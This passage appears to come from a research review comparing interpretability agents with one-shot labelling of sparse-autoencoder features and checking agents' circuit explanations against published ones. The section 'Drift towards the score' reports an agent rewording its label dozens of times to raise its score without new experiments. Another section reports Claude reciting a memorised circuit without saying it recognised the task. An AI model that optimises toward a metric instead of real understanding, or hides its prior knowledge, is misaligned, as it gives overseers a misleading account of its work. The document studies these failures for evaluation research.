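Some false hypotheses can also pass. If two properties always occur together in the dataset, causal scrubbing can't show which one a component detects. A hypothesis can also score too high if it leaves out components that work against the correct answer, since replacing their outputs may improve performance. To expose such omissions, Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add details to the hypothesis in whatever way changes its score most. A second agent could perhaps be the adversary. In the worst case, the computation grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

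It is also unclear how high a score has to be. In a later comment on the work, one of the researchers regretted thinking they knew how to interpret the percentages. In another comment, co-author Buck Shlegeris wrote that the low scores had helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research. He recommended judging methods by whether they help with practical tasks. Other researchers have had more success with very small models, where explanations of how a network does modular arithmetic held up well.

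*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applies simpler statistical tests to six published circuits. The tests check whether each circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit and whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts. An agent could run these tests with only a list of components and a task, but they would not check its description of each component's role.

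## Whether experimenting beats one-shot labelling

Experiments take more work than writing a label in one pass, so they should produce better explanations. Three groups have compared agents with one-shot labelling on SAE features in language models, and their results seem to conflict. SAGE did much better than one-shot labelling. InterpAgent's revised labels usually ranked above the originals. The agent that Parkhamchuk and Payne built on top of Delphi did about as well as Delphi alone. Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in how the groups scored the labels.

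### SAGE's two scores

Han and colleagues used GPT-5 for both the SAGE agent and the one-shot labels, so SAGE did not benefit from a stronger model. They sampled ten features from each of four layers in three models and gave every label two scores.

For generative accuracy, a sentence written from the label succeeds if it activates the feature more than half as strongly as the strongest of the ten exemplars. Predictive accuracy is a simulation score on held-out texts, some with high activations and some with medium or low ones.

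| Model | Layer | Generative: one-shot | Generative: SAGE | Predictive: one-shot | Predictive: SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 11 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 23 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
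| Qwen3-4B | 11 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 7 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 11 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 23 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Averaged over the twelve settings, generative accuracy nearly doubled with SAGE, from 0.30 to 0.59, while predictive accuracy rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. The paper gives no margins of error, and with only ten features per layer, a jump like the one from 0.12 to 0.67 could be due largely to which features were sampled. The direction of the difference is more certain, because SAGE had the higher generative score in all twelve settings. The chance of that would be 1 in 4,096 if its labels were no better than the others.

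The first gain is larger partly because SAGE works towards almost exactly what generative accuracy measures. In its loop, GPT-5 writes a text from a hypothesis and checks whether the text strongly activates the feature, as the generative accuracy test also does. The finished labels often name the words that activated the feature. For the feature about thread safety, the one-shot label mentions synchronization mechanisms in general, while SAGE's label lists Python's RLock, C++'s mutex and Java's "synchronized". Anyone writing a test sentence from SAGE's label will probably copy one of those words.

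Naming the words that activate a feature improves a label, but a label that names only one of ten such words can still get a perfect generative score. Predictive accuracy falls when a label misses activations, so SAGE's small gain in predictive accuracy suggests that its labels became more exact but not much more complete.

The paper's only ablation doesn't show how much the experiments contributed. It varies $k$, which the paper defines as the number of exemplars in the set-up but as the number of initial explanations in the ablation. Whichever it was, raising it from 5 to 15 hardly changed predictive accuracy. HYVE's developers tested a version of their method for circuits that kept the hypotheses and dropped the experiments, but Han and colleagues did not do this for SAGE. They also did not give the one-shot method several attempts to match SAGE's larger budget.

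A better one-shot labeller can achieve part of the same gain. He et al. measured generative accuracy at two layers in each of three models. Averaged over the six layers, accuracy was 27% for Neuronpedia's default labels, 41% for labels from GPT-5, 43% for labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 49% for their own explainer, which labelled each feature in a single pass. During training, the explainer had proposed several labels for each feature, and a program had tested texts written from those labels and favoured the labels whose texts produced the strongest activations. These experiments did not have to be repeated for new features.

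SAGE did less well on a score that also tests where a label's boundaries lie. In *From Input to Output*, a language model writes texts that should activate the feature and closely related texts that should not. If $A$ is the share of the first group that activates the feature and $B$ is the share of the second group that does not, the input score is

$$S = \frac{2AB}{A+B}$$

On 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, SAGE scored 78.3%. The paper's own agent, DAFI, scored 82.1% with its first hypotheses and 91.4% after up to ten rounds of refinement. DAFI's first hypotheses did better than SAGE's final labels, and the starting label mattered as much as the refinement. The nine-point gain from refinement is also hard to interpret because DAFI used the same score as feedback. When an agent tries many versions and keeps the highest-scoring one, some of the improvement comes from luck.

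### One label against four

Luck matters even more in InterpAgent's results. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a refined hypothesis ranked first for 83% of features with Claude 4 Sonnet as the backbone, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64% with GPT-4o mini. They conclude that refinement consistently outperforms the one-shot baseline.

Up to four refinements compete against one label, so these figures have to beat the 80% expected by chance if all five were equally good. An appendix breaks the results down by round. Each row shows how often each label ranked first, and an even split would put 20% in every column.

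| Backbone and layer | Features | One-shot | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, layer 17 | 60 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 17 | 200 | 20.5% | 24.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 13 | 100 | 21.0% | 27.0% | 18.0% | 21.0% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, layer 17 | 100 | 34.0% | 6.0% | 18.0% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
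| GPT-4o mini, layer 13 | 1,500 | 39.1% | 9.1% | 17.6% | 16.2% | 18.1% |

With Claude, the one-shot label came first for 10 of 60 features, where an even split would give 12. With Gemini, it came first for 62 of 300, where an even split would give 60. A chi-squared test finds no significant departure from an even split in any of these three rows (p = 0.88, 0.51 and 0.27). With GPT-4o mini, the one-shot label came first for about 620 of 1,600 features, nearly twice as many as an even split would give.

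The paper doesn't compare its win rates with chance. According to the paper, the improvement tends to appear in the first one or two rounds, but only Gemini's results fit this. With Claude, the fourth round won most often. With GPT-4o mini, the first refinement won less often than any other label.

The 80% figure treats the five labels as interchangeable, but the refinements build on one another and often differ by only a few words. If all four refinements were really the same label, the refined one would win half the time by chance. Some runs may also have stopped before the fourth round, and with only two refinements the chance figure is 67%. The right chance figure for InterpAgent could therefore be anywhere from about 50% to 80%. At 50%, Claude's 83% and Gemini's 79% would be good evidence for refinement, and even GPT-4o mini's 64% would count in its favour. At 80%, only GPT-4o mini's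 result would differ much from chance, and it would count against refinement.

Win rates also don't measure how much better or worse a label is. The loop found a much better label for the informal French feature, but its refinements of the code-and-equations label all ranked below the one-shot version. If the loop greatly improves a few labels and slightly worsens many others, it may be worth running even if it wins less than half the time.

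A fair test would choose one refined label for each feature by a rule set in advance, such as taking the last one. It would then compare that label with the one-shot label on texts not used to write either, so the win rate expected by chance would be exactly 50%. About 200 features would be enough to detect a true win rate of 60% four times out of five.

Two more baselines would show where any benefit came from. The first would be to generate five one-shot labels from different samples of exemplars and keep the best, which gives the simple method as many attempts as the agent. The second would be to generate a label in one pass from the results of fixed experiments, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) does for circuits. If the agent beat the second baseline, then choosing its own experiments helped.

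### Delphi, an agent and human experts

Parkhamchuk and Payne began their study by looking for faults in one-shot labels. Working in late 2025 in SPAR, a mentored research programme on AI alignment, they checked Delphi's labels for the first 50 features of an SAE at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. A label had to cover most of a feature's activations in one or two short sentences, with clear boundaries that held up when the researchers tried to break them. It also had to mention any clear effect the feature had on the model's output. Nineteen of the 50 labels did not meet these criteria.

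| Fault | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A long list of tokens that omits a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
| Describes only the inputs of a feature that is better explained by its effect on the output | 7 | A feature that anticipates words related to applications |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words on days and times, where 14 would do |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings" for tokens that end in "u" |

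The failure rate of 38% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and the same people set the standard and judged the labels. Only two of the 19 labels that failed were plainly false, and most of the others were incomplete or hard to use.

The agent had tools to address each fault. It could write the four kinds of test text, sample weaker activations, see which tokens a feature promotes, and steer the model. It did better than Delphi on some of the faulty labels. For example, Delphi had labelled one feature as responding to the preposition "on", but the agent found that it responds to nouns related to television.

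Parkhamchuk and Payne then compared labels written by Delphi, by the agent and by human interpretability researchers for 27 features. These researchers could test prompts and steer the model on Neuronpedia. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automated labels and was also the reader for scoring. The embedding score doesn't require a reader because it measures how well the similarity between a label and each text separates activating texts from others.

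| Source of labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The agent and Delphi are too close to separate with 27 features. Surprisingly, the experts scored 58% on detection, 27 points below Delphi, even though they had set out to meet the standard that many of Delphi's labels had failed.

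### The "so far" label

For example, Delphi labelled one feature "so far", and that label scored 97.5% on detection. The experts had found that the feature also responds to "thus far" and "to date". Their label, which covered all three phrases and specified which word activates the feature in each, scored 59%.

A text containing "so far" fits both labels, so a careful reader of the longer label should accept every text that the shorter one accepts. The extra phrases could lower the score only by making the reader accept texts that don't activate the feature. If half the test texts activated the feature, "thus far" or "to date" would have to appear in about three-quarters of the rest to cause a drop this large, and these phrases are far rarer than that in ordinary text. Parkhamchuk and Payne's explanation, that the qualifications confused the reader, is more likely.

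Another expert label, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, was accurate in manual tests but scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. An uninformative label should score close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing, so the reader must have been applying this one in the wrong direction.

The embedding scores also suggest that the experts' labels weren't simply describing the wrong subject. The experts were less than two points behind the automated methods on this measure, compared with more than 20 on detection. The smaller gap might partly be because the embedding score is too crude to distinguish good labels from bad ones.

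### Drift towards the score

The agent could request a score for its label at any point, which affected how it worked. In one run, it tested four theories over five rounds, then rephrased its label 45 times to gain two percentage points without running another experiment. In several other runs, it reached a correct explanation and then made it worse by continuing to revise it. Long runs used 60,000 to 350,000 tokens, and the agent often lost track of its early findings. It did better when it could save those findings and reread them before writing the final label.

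As the developers revised the agent's instructions to raise its scores, its labels became more like Delphi's, and the two methods' scores came to correlate at 0.81. A simple script that tried several styles of label and kept the one with the highest score outscored both Delphi and the agent. The script ran no experiments, so these scores can rise without any new knowledge of the feature.

SAGE had the opposite incentive, which was to activate the feature with new text, and it did much better than one-shot labels at this. On text from the corpus, where one-shot labels get their evidence, SAGE had a small advantage and Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent had none. The results of both studies fit a difference between new text and corpus text better than the idea that one agent works and the other doesn't, although SAGE also had a stronger backbone model.

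### Features that are better explained by their output

Seven of the 50 features in the SPAR study were output-centred, meaning that their effect on the next token explains them better than the inputs that activate them. For the feature that anticipates words related to applications, the experts described this effect and scored 55% on detection, while Delphi described the inputs and scored 85.5%. Detection and fuzzing test only whether a reader can tell where a feature activates, so correctly describing its effect does not raise the score. For that reason, the agent rarely used steering, which could have revealed such effects.

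Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same weakness across thousands of features, where exemplar-based labels did worse than output-based ones at identifying steered text. They produced the output-based labels in two ways. VocabProj applies the logit lens to the feature's direction and gives the explainer the 50 tokens that direction most promotes and the 50 it most suppresses. TokenChange runs the model on 32 short passages with and without the feature amplified, and lists the tokens whose logits change most.

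The output test used in this comparison is reportedly fairly noisy, and steering worked less well for features of MLP layers. Both methods describe features through the model's vocabulary, so neither is much use for a feature that tracks something like a token's position.

It is also unclear how many features need this kind of description. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared input and output labels for 100 Gemma 2 features, using only labels that had passed their tests.

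| Relation between the two labels | Share |
|---|---|
| Much the same | 41% |
| The output label is a more general version | 23% |
| They describe different aspects that make sense together | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

*From Input to Output* reports that inputs and outputs had different meanings for 70.7% of the features for which DAFI had reliable descriptions of both. The SPAR study's figure is lower, at about 15%, because it includes only features for which an input label is the wrong kind of explanation.

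Finding these effects doesn't necessarily require an agent. VocabProj takes very little compute, and EleutherAI had already noted that promoted tokens are useful for sharpening labels. Delphi's prompt does not include these tokens, and adding them might have fixed several of the seven faulty labels.

An agent can still describe a feature's effects more fully. *From Input to Output* scores an output description by how much of the increase in logits it accounts for, minus a penalty if it also covers tokens that the feature suppresses. DAFI averaged 66.7% on this score and TokenChange 27.8%, but DAFI revised its descriptions using the score, while TokenChange wrote only one. A second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with 87% of the pass-or-fail decisions, so the result doesn't depend heavily on the choice of judge.

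Experiments have a clearer advantage when there are no exemplars. Some SAE features appear dead because nothing in the corpus activates them, so a one-shot labeller has nothing to read. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built new prompts from the tokens that these features promote or suppress. They activated 62% of the apparently dead features from Gemma 2's residual stream, the internal state that passes from layer to layer, and 9% of those from its MLP layers. In most cases, a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough.

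### Scores from random networks

A high score can be accurate and still be little evidence of what a network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of several sizes and on copies with random weights. They used Llama 3.1 70B to label 100 features from each SAE, then compared the labels' fuzzing scores. The scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model (6.9 billion parameters) overlapped.

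The researchers also ran a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, and scores fell almost to chance. The fuzzing score therefore measures whether a feature follows a consistent pattern, but a random network contains consistent patterns too. It turns the word "stop" into a similar internal state each time, so an SAE can find a feature for "stop", and the label "the word 'stop'" will be correct.

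Heap and colleagues used each feature's top examples to calculate the entropy of its activation across tokens, which measures how widely the activation is spread. A feature that responds only to "stop" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features there are more abstract. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

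The paper's title overstates its results. In the smallest models, with 70 million parameters, random versions scored noticeably lower than trained ones, and earlier work on one-layer models also found a clear difference. The experiments cover one family of models and one explainer. The paper claims only that high average scores don't show that SAEs find more in trained networks than in random ones.

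The result of comparing agents with one-shot labels therefore depends on the mix of features. If most of the sampled features respond to single words, both methods will score well and the average will hide any difference on harder features. Generative accuracy has the same weakness, since a sentence containing "stop" would also activate the feature in the random network. Nobody seems to have run an interpretability agent on a random network. Doing so would show how often the agent invents an abstract explanation for a feature that has no learned meaning.

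### Weak agents, faulty scores or difficult features

The tie in the SPAR study could mean that the agent was poor, that the scoring did not detect better labels, or that many features have no short description. Parkhamchuk and Payne lean towards the last, though they call their evidence weak. They grouped the 27 features by the share of each feature's activation that falls on its most common token. They averaged the scores within each group, and "best" uses each feature's highest-scoring label.

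| Share on the most common token | Features | Best | Delphi | Agent | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | 91.6% | 89.5% | 91.6% | 70.0% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 12 | 89.3% | 87.2% | 83.1% | 70.2% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 | 79.0% | 77.6% | 75.6% | 67.0% |
| Below 0.1 | 5 | 76.7% | 76.2% | 74.2% | 59.5% |

Even the best scores fall as activation spreads over more tokens. This could be because those features have no short description, but the scores would also fall if the reader found "contains this word" easier to apply than a rule about meaning. The experts' low scores don't help establish a ceiling either, since the "so far" example shows that a better label can score much worse.

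The agent forgot findings, stopped experimenting too early and spent its effort on rewording. It also ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and InterpAgent's refinements won more often with stronger models. More effort can help too. In *From Input to Output*, Claude Code's input score was 84% on a restricted budget and 94% on an unrestricted one, although on only 25 features. *SAEScientist-Bench* found that success depended less on how much an agent explored than on how well it tested hypotheses and chose counterexamples. But the agent's weaknesses can't explain why human experts scored 23 points below it on detection.

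Faulty scores are the best-supported explanation, because they account for the experts' results and for the script that beat both methods without doing any experiments. The other two explanations are still possible. Replacing the language-model reader with people who have seen only the labels could separate faulty scores from difficult features. If people could use the experts' labels to predict activations on the widely spread features, the problem would be the reader; otherwise it would be the labels or the features.

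### Cost and when to use each method

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured how many model calls and how much time both methods took on the same 26 features with GPT-4o mini. A one-shot label took one call and about seven seconds, while four rounds of refinement took 13 calls and about three minutes. The last column of the table scales these measurements up to 16,384 features, the number in one of the smaller Gemma 2 SAEs.

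| Method | Model | Cost per feature | Cost for one SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot label | GPT-4o mini | $0.0002 | $3 |
| InterpAgent | GPT-4o mini | $0.0061 | $100 |
| InterpAgent (projected) | GPT-5.4 | $0.124 | $2,000 |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent | Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.39 to $1.70 | $6,400 to $28,000 |

The projected cost for GPT-5.4 is probably too low. The same calculation gives $0.002 for GPT-4o mini, about a third of the measured cost, so GPT-5.4 might really cost $0.40. Agents that run more experiments use far more tokens. In *From Input to Output*, SAGE used about 796,000 tokens per feature and DAFI 758,000, compared with fewer than 5,000 for TokenChange. Claude Code without a budget used 13.3 million.

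One-shot labels are the sensible choice for a whole SAE, where they mainly help people find features worth a closer look. Using a stronger explainer and adding a list of promoted tokens improves the labels at a much lower cost than running an agent. Experiments are also unlikely to add much when the exemplars already show the pattern clearly. On FIND's single-concept functions, for example, GPT-4 scored no higher after running its own tests.

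For steering, directly testing how a feature affects the output is more useful than improving its input label. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) amplifies a feature during a single run on a neutral prompt and checks the rank and probability of the tokens that represent the feature's concept. Features that do well on this test are more likely to steer the model effectively.

An agent is worth its cost when a decision depends on a few features and a mistake about which inputs activate them would matter. For example, if a company wanted to flag legal documents with the feature for recorded evidence, a few dollars would be a small price to learn beforehand whether the feature also responds to music videos. Agents also suit features with no exemplars, or sets of features too small to justify scanning a large corpus. In these cases, DAFI can insert each token of the model's vocabulary into a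 short template and see which ones activate the feature. After refinement, labels that began this way reached an input score of 88.5%, about three points lower than labels that began with exemplars.

A quick test can help decide which labels need an agent. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had a language model write five sentences that should activate a feature according to its label and five that should not. The label passes if the first five have a higher average activation. This is too lenient to show that a label is right, because the second five are unrelated to the label. The test would be stricter if the second five almost fit the label, and if it also included some text from the corpus that activates the feature more weakly.

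## Checking agents against published findings

Detection, fuzzing and generative accuracy all compare a description with a feature's activations. An attention head has no single activation to predict, so researchers often check an agent's account of a circuit against a published one. Tal Haklay and colleagues tried this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* and found several ways the comparison can mislead.

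### Six published circuits

Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that explains one component at a time. It starts with example prompts, the component's logit lens results and, for attention heads, attention patterns. It can then request the same data for new prompts, or patch activations from one prompt into another. In each round it forms three to five hypotheses (its instructions allow as few as two) and states the purpose of every experiment. It averaged 14.2 tool calls per component. Finally, Claude groups the components by function.

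The researchers compared the results with human explanations of six circuits.

| Task | Model | Example prompt | Expected next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | GPT-2 Small | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | As above | Mary |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 Small | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | Any number above 32 |
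| Acronyms | GPT-2 Small | The Chief Executive Officer -> CE | O |
| Coloured objects | GPT-2 XL | A list with a blue pencil, then a question about the pencil's colour | blue |
| Entity tracking | LLaMA-7B | A list of objects in boxes, then "Box F contains the" | The object in Box F |

The best-known circuit is the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 Small, which Kevin Wang and colleagues published in 2022. In their account, some attention heads detect that a name, such as "John", appears twice. S-inhibition heads steer attention away from the repeated name, and name mover heads copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence.

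In one run the agent studied head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9), a name mover. It saw that the head attended mostly to the person who was not giving anything. It tried other verbs, swapped the order of the names, added a third person and patched the head. It concluded that the head picks out the person who isn't acting and promotes that name, and that it does this for people but not for companies or celestial bodies. This is close to the published account, but it attributes the selection of the name to head 9.9, when the S-inhibition heads largely determine it. An agent that studies one component at a time can easily make this mistake.

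The baseline was a one-shot system with the same backbone, which received the results of a fixed set of experiments and could not ask for more. GPT-5 judged both systems' explanations against the human ones. The agent seemed competitive with the experts, but the one-shot system did about as well. Haklay and colleagues argue that this kind of comparison cannot settle whether the agent gained much from choosing its own experiments.

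### Doubtful published labels

The published explanations may be wrong or incomplete. The researchers examined a head with the published label "previous-token head" and found that it attended most strongly to the previous token in only 42% of 150 examples. An agent that noticed this and described the head differently would lose marks.

They found more cases in the entity-tracking circuit, where 40 heads are labeled "value fetcher". These heads are supposed to attend to the object in the box that the prompt asks about and copy it to the end. Across 500 examples, only 12 of the 40 attended most strongly to the correct object at least half the time, and head 14.13 did so in 2% of cases. For five of the heads, the logit lens ranked a wrong object from the prompt first in more than half of the examples.

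The label may still be fair to the group as a whole. A prompt can list seven boxes, so a head that finds the right object 30% of the time does about twice as well as chance, and 40 such heads together could be reliable. But agents are scored on each head separately, and the label is a poor reference for that. The published groups also overlap. Head 11.23 belongs to three of the four groups in this circuit, so an agent that puts it in only one cannot fully match the experts' grouping.

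### Final answers hide the process

Comparing final explanations also ignores how a system reached them. The agent often tested whether its hypothesis held beyond the prompts it had been given. To test whether one IOI head depended on the idea of giving or on grammatical roles, it wrote a prompt in which a company and a client discuss terms and the company sends a proposal. The one-shot system could not run such tests, but it would get the same score as the agent if it gave the same explanation of the head.

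HYVE's developers ran into this problem when Claude Code matched HYVE's task accuracy but often skipped causal tests. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) describes an agent that reviews research by checking whether a study followed its plan, its experiments can be rerun and its findings generalise.

### Reciting a circuit from memory

The backbone's training data may also have included the answer. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 to describe the IOI circuit without running experiments or using the web. Claude identified 16 of the 18 heads in their reference list by layer and head number, and placed each in the correct one of six groups. It left out the two negative name movers, which lower the scores of the names they attend to, and added two wrong entries to the list of heads that detect repeated names. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled the circuit, but less accurately,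 and gave the wrong title for the paper.

A researcher who looked only for signs of copying in the agent's ordinary output could have missed this problem. Claude did not mention during the analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations did not use the published terms, although one from the one-shot system called head 9.9 a "name mover". Both systems also made mistakes about the circuit, even though Claude could largely recite it.

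A model may be able to guess what a circuit does without remembering it. Claude said that it did not know the entity-tracking circuit and could not name its heads. It then suggested that early heads would link each object to its box, and that later heads would find the box in the question and copy its contents. This broadly resembles the published account. Most explained circuits perform simple tasks, which have a limited number of sensible solutions.

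### Adding noise to the results

To find out how much Claude relied on its experiments, the researchers corrupted the results before it saw them. For each result $r$, they made a randomly shuffled version $\tilde r$ and mixed the two:

$$r_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,r + \alpha\,\tilde r$$

$r$ can be a head's attention weights, the logit lens's probabilities or the changes in probability after patching. At $\alpha = 0$ Claude receives the true result, and at $\alpha = 1$ it receives only the shuffled one. If Claude answered purely from memory, the noise would not change its answers.

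The researchers ran both systems on IOI at seven noise levels $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, with three random seeds. The explanations became substantially less accurate once $\alpha$ was above 0.7, so memory alone can't account for the results. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed, which is harder to interpret.

Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the correct name, and shuffling moves this weight to another token. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the correct name and the random token each have about 40%. At 0.7, the correct name has 24% and the random token 56%. But Claude sees several prompts, and if each is shuffled separately, the false peak lands on a different token each time while the weaker true peak stays on the correct name. Claude could therefore recover the pattern by comparing the prompts carefully. It could also identify the true peak if it remembers the circuit, because a name mover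 would be expected to attend to the correct name.

The fall in accuracy at high noise doesn't rule out that memory helped at low noise either, because Claude may rely on memory only when the data don't contradict it. Adding a second circuit that Claude has never read about would make the test more informative. If accuracy on that circuit began to fall at a much lower noise level, memory would probably explain the difference.

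### Swapping heads that do the same job

Haklay and colleagues also propose a check that needs no human explanations. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the network's output. An attention head has two separate parts. The key and query weights (KQ) determine which tokens it attends to, and the output and value weights (OV) determine what it copies from them. The researchers swap each part in turn and define the distance between two heads as

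$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)}+\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right)$$

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the network's next-token probabilities differ before and after the swap:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q),\qquad \text{KL}(P\,\|\,M)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{M(x)}$$

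Swapping the parts separately matters for heads in the same layer. The network adds the heads' outputs together, so exchanging two whole heads would change nothing, regardless of what the heads do.

The distances, measured on 40 examples per task, show whether the heads in a group belong together. For each head $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other heads in its own group and $b_i$ its average distance to the nearest other group. The silhouette score is

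$$s_i=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)}$$

It ranges from −1 to 1, and a grouping's score is the average over all its heads. Take four invented heads with these distances:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.1 | – | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.3 | – | 0.2 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | – |

If an agent groups A with B and C with D, head A has $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.4$, so its score is $0.3/0.4 = 0.75$. The other three heads score 0.75, 0.43 and 0.56, for an average of 0.62. If the agent instead groups A with C and B with D, every head is closer to the other group than to its partner, and the average falls to −0.44.

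The next table gives the scores for the real circuits. The last column is Kendall's $\tau$, which measures how similarly the systems' groupings rank by silhouette score and by agreement with the published groups.

| Task | Random groups | Expert groups | Agent: mean (best) | One-shot: mean (best) | $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) | 0.74 |
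| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) | 0.32 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) | 0.38 |

Both systems did better than random grouping on every task, but usually worse than the experts. Neither system was consistently better than the other, so this measure, like the comparison with published explanations, doesn't show an advantage for the agent. The best runs beat the experts on some tasks, but scores varied so much between runs that some of this is probably luck.

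The expert groups themselves score low. The published groups for coloured objects score 0.02, so this measure barely distinguishes them. Either the groups are poor or swapping weights fails to capture what their heads have in common.

The correlations are positive and statistically significant for four tasks. Ignoring ties, a $\tau$ of 0.74 means that the two measures rank 87% of pairs of groupings in the same order. For IOI in Pythia-160M the figure is 52%, about what chance would give (p = 0.81). This may be partly because four of the 14 heads in that circuit are alone in their published groups, and a head on its own conventionally scores zero. The validation is somewhat circular, since it checks the new measure against published labels that the paper itself questions.

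Two heads can have a low distance without sharing a function, because swapping them will change little if neither matters much for the task. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, studied whole layers and compared exchanging two layers' weights with copying one layer's weights over the other's. Exchanging was never more disruptive than copying, because both layers' computations still take place, only in a different order. In Qwen3-8B, the two tests gave different results about which layers the model could do without. An exchange can therefore make two components look more alike than a replacement would.

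The main weakness of the swap measure is that it tests how an agent groups the heads but not how it describes them. An agent could group the three name movers together, describe them as heads that detect punctuation, and get the same score as if it had described them correctly. The measure is also no use for the greater-than circuit, because all eight attention heads have the same published role and there is no second group to compare them with.

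### Remedies for memory

The most direct remedy is to use circuits that cannot have been described in the backbone's training data, as Khan and colleagues did with the arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B. Each circuit is useful only for a short time, though, because the next generation of models may be trained on the paper. Using such circuits also doesn't prevent informed guessing.

Constructed networks, such as those in AgenticInterpBench, stay useful as tests for longer because researchers can keep generating new ones. They also don't depend on an expert's interpretation. However, Gemini's results with HYVE suggest that agents that succeed on them may not succeed on real circuits.

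A third option is to alter a familiar task so that the published answer no longer applies. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) illustrates how this might work by comparing the circuit for prompts that describe what is in each box with the circuit for prompts that put new objects into boxes. The circuits had almost no heads in common in two of the four groups of heads, so an agent that recited the head numbers from one circuit would get those groups wrong in the other. But patching heads between the circuits showed that one of those two groups served a similar function in both. So even when an altered task rules out reciting head numbers, an agent may still be able to recite what such heads generally do.

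IOI is still useful as a test. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding circuits, describes IOI as the most replicated task in its field and uses the published roles to check six search algorithms. Those algorithms only calculate scores for parts of a network, so memorized findings can't affect their results. With a language model, a simple way to check for memorized findings is to ask it about the circuit before running any experiments, as Haklay and colleagues did.

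### Several valid circuits for one behaviour

Even a perfect memory test would not show whether there is a single correct explanation to compare with. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined this question in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

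The researchers ran every possible subnetwork on its own, and 85 of them reproduced the behaviour perfectly. In each of these circuits, they then looked for ways to read the neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, consistent with their activations. They found an average of 535.8 such readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in all. They also took two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that matched them under intervention. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

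XOR has only four possible inputs, which puts few constraints on an explanation, but the problem got worse in larger networks. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Language models learn far more tasks than that, but they are also far larger, and these experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

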